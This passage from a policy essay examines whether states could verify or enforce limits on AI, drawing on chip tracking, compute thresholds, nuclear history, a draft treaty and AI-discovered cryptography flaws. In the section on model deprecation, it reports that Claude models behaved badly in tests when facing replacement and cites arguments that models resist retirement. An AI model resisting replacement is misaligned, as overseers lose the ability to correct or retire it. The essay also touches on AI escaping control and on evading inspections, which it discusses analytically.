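A more hopeful idea is to keep a model's weights encrypted so that only approved chips can read them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that security features in chips, or devices that monitor the traffic between them, might one day show that a model had stayed contained in this way. A state could then perhaps give up the model by destroying the keys, which are much fewer and smaller than the copies of the weights. Nobody has built such a system to a standard that rival governments would trust, and it would not help with models that already exist.

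It would not help with open-weight models either, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter defending this practice, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX soon joined them, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). They may be right to defend openness, but once a developer publishes a model, no one can realistically recall it. Even if a government made the original developer delete its copy, thousands of others would remain.

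### Counting chips

Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for their memory and machine tools. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A state that wanted to make its own chips in secret would need one of the most complicated industrial processes in the world.

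Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. If each one draws 700 watts, 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much electricity as 50,000 American homes use. They also need a big building, a strong grid connection and a way to remove the heat. Satellites can often find such sites but may not be able to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, or from some other kinds of industrial building. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

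The difficulty is the number of chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart found no central register of the millions that existed in 2024, and the total has grown quickly since. Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 of one type in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Governments have destroyed even larger numbers of landmines, but a few thousand overlooked AI chips might give a state a new capability, which the same number of mines would not.

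Smuggling makes the count less reliable, and so do military data centres, which a government may refuse to open for the same reasons Iraq did not want inspectors in its palaces.

Export controls may give inspectors some early practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists checks that the United States could use on chips it has sold abroad, including live video tours in which an auditor tells the person with the camera where to go. Such checks could later help verify a wider agreement, but buyers accept them now partly because they want the chips, and a rival government with its own supply would have less reason to agree.

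### Checking what the chips do

Few governments would destroy their AI chips the way some destroyed their chemical weapons plants, because the chips also run hospital software and translation services. Inspectors would therefore mostly have to check how a state uses its chips.

Baker and colleagues give inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and to rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Their paper, written mostly at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes six "layers" of evidence. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, with one layer tapping the network between them and the other using sensors to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

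In one method that uses the sensors, the operator keeps a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors choose some of these jobs and repeat parts of them in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If a job's results match, they accept that it ran as declared and count its computing time as confirmed work. They then estimate the chips' total work from power readings, subtract the confirmed work, and check whether the remainder is large enough to hide a banned training run.

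Accounting for computation is much like accounting for uranium, and in both cases inspectors can miss small amounts. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips then does about 1.26 × 10^27 operations a year and could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of the year's operations, the missing 5% is about 6 × 10^25, too few for a run of that size. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, they would have to account for more than 99.9%.

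Another approach would make large training runs impractical. An operator could connect its chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer written questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the best options if governments need something soon, though the slow links would also hinder legitimate work with images and video.

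The table gives Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how ready the main methods are, except in the last two rows, which summarize Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips and count them on site | Declared chips are present | Less than a year |
| Watch the doors and perimeter | Nobody is removing chips | Less than two years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | No large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
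| Chips that report their location | Where each chip is | Two to four years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing | One to two years, then about a year to fit |
| Stronger security inside new chips | What the chip is doing | Three to five years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Available, but effectiveness unclear |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared work is real | Technical problems unsolved |

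These are informed guesses, and most assume that someone pays for the work. Both papers conclude a good system is possible, but Scher and Thiergart say the "vast majority" of the methods need years of development first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

Researchers have made some progress since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, which would avoid fitting a device to every chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current going into an Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, to check what it is running. Inspecting a data centre whose owner is trying to cheat would be much harder than checking one chip in an experiment.

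Physical inspection is still the most practical method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor chips continuously. If two governments trusted no other method, they could switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end all the useful work the chips do.

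These methods handle small-scale use poorly. Baker and colleagues limit most of their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, partly to keep inspectors away from ordinary businesses and home computers. They acknowledge that someone might do serious harm with a leading model on a much smaller scale. Chip inspections could therefore help stop a state from training a new model, but would be much worse at showing that it had stopped using an old one.

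### How a compute limit wears out

Limits on AI often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. It is a convenient measure because operations require chips, time and electricity. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year.

If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will take 10^26 / g^t operations after t years. The requirement reaches 10^24, a hundredth of the original, when g^t = 100, so t = 2 / log₁₀(g).

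| Yearly factor, g | Years until 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.1 |

The original run would occupy 100,000 of the chips assumed above for 29 days. The later run would occupy only 1,000 for the same time and draw less than a megawatt. It would fit in an ordinary industrial building, and inspectors looking for huge power connections would miss it.

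Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The higher figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares the models that needed the least computing to reach each level of performance between 2023 and 2025. One way of averaging the results gives 60 and another gives 16. The post's final estimate for the following year is about 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. An earlier paper, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, found about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources whose estimates are also about 3 or 4.

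Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might vary from day to day. The estimates he collected run from 1.1 to 300. The rate is hard to measure because companies often keep their training compute secret and tests of ability go out of date too quickly to show a long trend. Developers may also tune their models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. A government setting a limit on training compute should probably plan for a yearly factor of about 10 and be ready for the limit to fail much sooner.

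A limit might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, both of which help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison Ho describes, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If governments stopped runs from growing, much of this effect might disappear, and g would fall.

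*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers contrary evidence about how much computing researchers need to make a discovery. It examined 36 improvements used in two well-known models. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight advanced chips, or with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The two findings are compatible, because an idea can take little computing to discover and still help mainly in large runs. Under a limit on computing, researchers would probably keep having ideas but get less out of many of them.

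Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would bring more and smaller data centres under inspection. They could also restrict the research behind these improvements, which would mean trying to control know-how. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for leading AI development or advanced chipmaking. Barnett thinks top AI researchers are so few that a state could not easily recruit them for a secret programme without other governments noticing.

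Watching researchers has a mixed record as a way to detect secret weapons programmes. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. But the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, even though the programme had an enormous staff. Watching researchers would also reveal less if AI systems could do the research themselves, and several companies are trying to build such systems.

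### A leaked exploit and a shelf of old models

Governments and companies have already kept digital capabilities they could have given up. In the two cases below, nobody had promised to destroy anything, so neither is retention in the strict sense.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Some officials thought the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. Others regarded doing so as "disarmament", according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit*. The agency used the tool for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

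Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. When the NSA realized this, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The group published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers and demanded money. The attack reached at least 150 countries, according to Reuters' *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the government for "stockpiling" flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the damage would have been far worse without the warning, because the attack worked only on computers without the fix (*WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*).

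The NSA could have given up EternalBlue by telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. A patch would have made every copy of the tool useless against updated computers, including copies the NSA did not know about, and other governments could have tested the patch themselves. A state cannot give up model weights this way, because patching other software does not stop a copied model from working. A patch would help only where the danger is a particular attack that defenders can block.

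The theft also shows how hard it is to keep a digital stock secure. Someone may notice a vial missing from a freezer, but the Shadow Brokers' copy of the NSA's files left the originals in place.

In November 2025, Anthropic publicly promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of any it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes gentler retirement will make this less likely. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

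Anthropic describes preserving its old models as a way of not "irreversibly closing any doors". American officials used much the same argument for keeping smallpox virus, but it is more persuasive here because old models are less capable than those already on sale. Anthropic retires models because of the cost of running them for the public, and storing them costs very little. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired that model in January 2026. It hopes eventually to make past models available to the public again.

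Some people want more than preservation. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, objects to the way companies retire models and argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it. The evidence comes largely from what models write about themselves, which is a poor guide to whether they feel anything. Still, a government that ordered a company to delete a model might meet resistance from people defending the model for its own sake, which WHO never faced over the smallpox virus.

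### What users would lose

The largest difference from smallpox is that many people use AI. Nobody outside a few laboratories would notice if the United States and Russia destroyed their variola virus. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it said the model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The company had an interest in making the order look disruptive, but even a tenth of that number would be far more people than have ever depended on a banned weapon.

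The size of the possible harm, H, cancelled out in the smallpox model, but it matters when a capability has a yearly civilian value, B. Leaving aside any protection against rivals, keeping the capability is worthwhile if doing so raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by less than B/H.

If an AI service is worth $100 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the limit is 1%. If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the limit is 0.01%. People who disagree about AI often differ on the cost of a catastrophe by at least a factor of 100, and there is no past AI catastrophe to measure, so better inspection of chips would not settle the argument.

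Barnett expects giving up AI to get harder as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on it. He would therefore let people keep using existing models and restrict the training of more dangerous ones. Users would lose much less this way, because nobody relies on a model that does not exist yet. It also avoids the problem of deleting weights, since there would be none to delete. Investors would still lose money, because many of the data centres under construction make financial sense only if models keep improving.

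A state might also try to keep the useful part of a model without the dangerous part, much as South Africa kept its reactor but switched it to low-enriched fuel, which cannot make a bomb without further enrichment. Fable 5 was partly an attempt at this. According to Bove, it had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, with more safeguards for general use. Those safeguards restricted what customers could do, but Anthropic still had the underlying capability.

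## What does the record imply for agreements to limit AI?

In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment because he thought the next dangerous technologies would copy themselves. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas an engineered microbe or a self-copying machine could multiply. Building nuclear weapons also required rare materials and a government's budget, but a small group might one day need little more than knowledge to do comparable harm. Joy doubted that any shield would work, so he saw limiting development as "the only realistic alternative."

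His favourite precedent was Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, and he hoped inspectors could build on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The United States did give up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme under a treaty that had no inspectors.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that a broad ban would need something close to a totalitarian state and would push the work underground. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Most later proposals to limit AI are also narrower than Joy's, and they differ mainly in what a state would give up and how much its rivals could verify.

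### Technologies that states dropped

In a survey for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists about twenty technologies that governments or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built, though some of his examples are more convincing than others. He argues that the record of restraint is better than many people expected at the time. This partly answers a common objection to Joy, that states never give up a technology that promises power.

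| Project | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns | Tight control, though not a complete ban | Long internal peace |
| American nuclear-powered bomber | Cancelled in 1961 | Heavy shielding, cost, better missiles |
| American nuclear-powered cruise missile | Cancelled in 1964 | Ballistic missiles did the job better; fallout |
| American rainmaking in the Vietnam War | Stopped in 1972 | Press exposure, doubtful results |
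| Half a billion copper needles in orbit, for American military radio | Launched in 1963, never repeated | Communications satellites |
| Soviet national computer network | Denied full funding in 1970 | Rivalry between ministries |
| American X-ray laser for shooting down missiles | Ended by the early 1990s | Tests never showed that it would work |
| American military plan for "machines that think" | Cut in the early 1990s | Results fell short of promises |

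Maas is right that governments sometimes give up workable technologies. Engineers ran the cruise missile's nuclear engine at full power on the ground a few weeks before the project ended. But fear of harm to the public was seldom the main reason for stopping, and in several cases the armed forces already had something better. The rainmaking flights stopped five years before the treaty against hostile weather modification opened for signature, although Maas credits treaties with ending them. The treaty may have helped keep the flights from starting again.

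This kind of restraint also wears off. Russia revived the idea of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and said in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. The United States is again planning weapons in orbit to shoot down missiles, another project on Maas's list.

The list supports the modest claim that a technology can look inevitable and still never arrive. It offers little evidence that states will give up a technology that works, makes money and has no substitute. Maas largely grants this, noting that past restraint was easier when a project took many years, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing useful along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. But there are many AI companies, they sell products at every stage of development, and the public uses what they make.

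### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control a new technology by agreement came less than a year after Hiroshima. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful enrichment plant from a military one, but if no state were allowed to run an enrichment plant, finding a state-run one would prove a violation.

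President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states destroy their bombs within three months and agree on controls afterwards. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

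Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he might have refused any version.

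Zaidi and Dafoe studied this period in 2021 for its lessons about AI. As Hatz summarizes their work, they blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. But they also see a rare moment in which serious people considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb made people willing to listen to proposals that would normally have sounded naive. This is a good argument for drafting AI agreements before a crisis, though the diplomats of 1946 had a draft ready and still failed.

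Hatz's review covers 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, and many warn against taking the comparison too far. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also have no shared experience like Hiroshima to persuade them of the danger. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They see no similar understanding about AI yet.

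Hatz replies that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it can teach us that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but if failures also count as useful, the analogy is very hard to discredit. The Baruch Plan is also a single case, so we can't know whether it would have turned out differently if Stalin had been less suspicious or Baruch less demanding.

### A draft agreement to stop early

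In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI. The statement did not explain how to enforce the ban.

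A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

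To enforce these limits, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and move any group of more than 16 advanced chips into a monitored building. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would reach the lower limit in 18 days but need about five years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore commit minor violations, but would need years to complete a run that the treaty bans outright.

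That protection depends on training methods not becoming much more efficient. If they became ten times as efficient each year, after two years a hidden cluster could do in 18 days what had taken it five years. Even if they became only three times as efficient each year, it would need less than seven months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

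A treaty to limit AI would have to take effect before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, inspectors would need to control every small cluster that could run a copy, and no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of such a model and continued progress in training methods. He recommends that governments undecided about a halt take less demanding steps now to keep the option open.

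The World Health Assembly could keep postponing its decision on destroying the smallpox stocks because the virus stayed in two laboratories and waiting closed off few options. But if a government postpones a decision on limiting AI, a ban may no longer be useful by the time it acts.

By the same argument, the draft treaty's weakest assumption is that existing models are safe enough to keep using, as the researchers judged in 2025. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, even if it could do little direct harm itself. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so some unreleased models may meet that definition or come close. If so, the treaty would also need the controls on everyday use that it was designed to avoid.

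Critics also object that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers to watch researchers and centralize computing, much as Kurzweil warned. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by a few company executives would concentrate power far more. That is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming will see the treaty as giving governments real new surveillance powers to prevent a danger that may not exist.

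The draft avoids one problem with the Baruch Plan, because neither country would have to disarm first, but both might still consider it unfair. A freeze would leave the United States with better models and more advanced chips, which Chinese officials might regard as locking in an American advantage. American officials might object that the United States was giving up a lead it could have extended. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

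### What the two governments have said

Neither government has shown much interest in such a treaty. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

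The Chinese government is more favourable to international rules in general. In July 2025 it published an action plan that supported a central role for the United Nations and common safety standards, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. But the plan set no limit on AI training, and much of it was about spreading the technology to more countries. The government would find it much harder to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre than to support a new organization.

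The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding and has no inspections. Both governments gave up little, since neither wanted to let AI make that decision.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing and suggest starting with small steps such as sharing information. They expect leaders to agree once they understand the risk. The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for doubt, because American and Soviet leaders understood what a nuclear war would do and still built tens of thousands of warheads.

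### Threatening sabotage

Other researchers have looked for arrangements that need less trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

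Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead. If one country seemed close to building AI that could dominate the others or escape its control, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying, then use hackers or a blackmailed insider to corrupt the training run, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the building only if these failed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the major powers.

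Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement. Large data centres are also easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take several times as long and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

But a rival has to know when to act. A government can see a nuclear missile being launched, whereas a training run that is about to produce a dangerous model looks much like one that is not. If the rival waits too long, the model will already exist and someone can copy it to another site. If it acts too early, it may start a war over a harmless model. Sabotage has also tended to delay programmes rather than end them. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran later installed many more.

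Hendrycks and colleagues see the need for better information, so they recommend that rivals agree on what would provoke an attack, open their data centres to some inspection, and perhaps use AI inspectors that report only whether a site is complying. They regard the standoff as temporary. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed. Both plans therefore need inspections and a threat of force. Under the treaty, a government would know in advance which training runs were forbidden, which should make an attack by mistake less likely.

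### Promising not to use an advantage

A state could also keep its most powerful AI and promise not to use it to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026) call this "restraint" in *Demonstrating Restraint*, although Maas uses the word for holding back a technology itself. They worry that China or Russia might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power, even if such power turned out to be impossible.

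Nixon made a promise of this kind in 1969, when he renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept the stockpile. Other governments could believe him partly because the United States would have risked retaliation if it broke its word. A country with an overwhelming advantage would have much less reason to fear retaliation. Its leaders or their intentions might also change once it had that advantage.

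Making a sacrifice now to seem trustworthy would not solve this problem. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to any American government, and that an aggressive one would gain another 50 by crushing its rivals later. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to look harmless, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 60, so rivals could not tell them apart by a sacrifice that a restrained government would be willing to make. A deposit that the United States would lose only by breaking its promise would be more convincing, but it would have to be worth more than 50.

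Patell and Guest also consider building AI that refuses to help with such an attack. They point out that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and that rivals would have to confirm that no other, secret model existed.

Their more hopeful argument is that rivals will also be unsure of the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 25% chance that it would then use it to destroy their state. Multiplied together, these give a 3% chance of destruction. If Chinese leaders would start a war at 2%, diplomacy that halved the 25% figure would prevent one by lowering the overall risk to 1.5%. An American promise not to destroy their state would not need to be fully believable, only believable enough to make war look like the worse choice. But it would not reduce the risk that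 the United States might lose control of the AI it had kept.

### Preparing instead of stopping

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on society's ability to cope. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to arrive more slowly, as people and organizations change. They want governments to reform their institutions, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

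Resilience works whether or not a rival cheats. A country with smallpox vaccine is safer from a hidden stock of the virus, even if nobody finds the stock. Microsoft's 2017 patch protected updated computers from every copy of the NSA's stolen hacking tool. Governments can also start building resilience without a treaty.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have better AI for months or years before everyone has repaired their systems. Which side is right probably depends on the danger. Software can be patched quickly, though not everyone installs the patch. A new vaccine takes longer, and there may be no comparable defence against an AI system that has escaped human control.

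### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent discovery by AI companies tests several of these ideas. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any affected method, said there was no immediate threat to the public, and had already told the US government.

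American agencies had issued two warnings three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

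The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). The companies' statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

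The day before the companies' statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but points out that people trust cryptography because experts keep trying to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in her field, and the joint statement cites her in support.

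Secrecy has a poor record of keeping powerful technologies from rivals. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its heavy security. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the new findings. China could also discover the weaknesses independently, since they are in the mathematics and anyone with a good enough model can look for them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others may soon do so too.

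The companies have restricted access to the findings, are keeping their methods secret, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two attacks found by AI, neither of which affected systems in use. The company apparently withholds only harmful findings, which is a sensible form of restraint.

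The companies still have the findings and the models that produced them, so this is not relinquishment. It is not strictly retention either, because nobody is known to have asked them to destroy the findings or the models. The closest parallel is the NSA's hacking tool, which the agency long kept secret from Microsoft. This time the government has warned the public within months. But it also knows something about the weaknesses, and an agency that spies on foreign communications has an obvious reason to want to exploit them.

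VandeHei also reports that the government has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is right, the United States is already secretly limiting AI while publicly opposing robust regulation. Secret limits may make Americans safer, but they cannot reassure China, which has no way of knowing which models the government stopped or kept for itself.

The weaknesses will lose most of their value if people switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the findings do not affect these methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. For new messages, switching would work like Microsoft's patch and make even stolen copies of the findings useless. It would not protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored.
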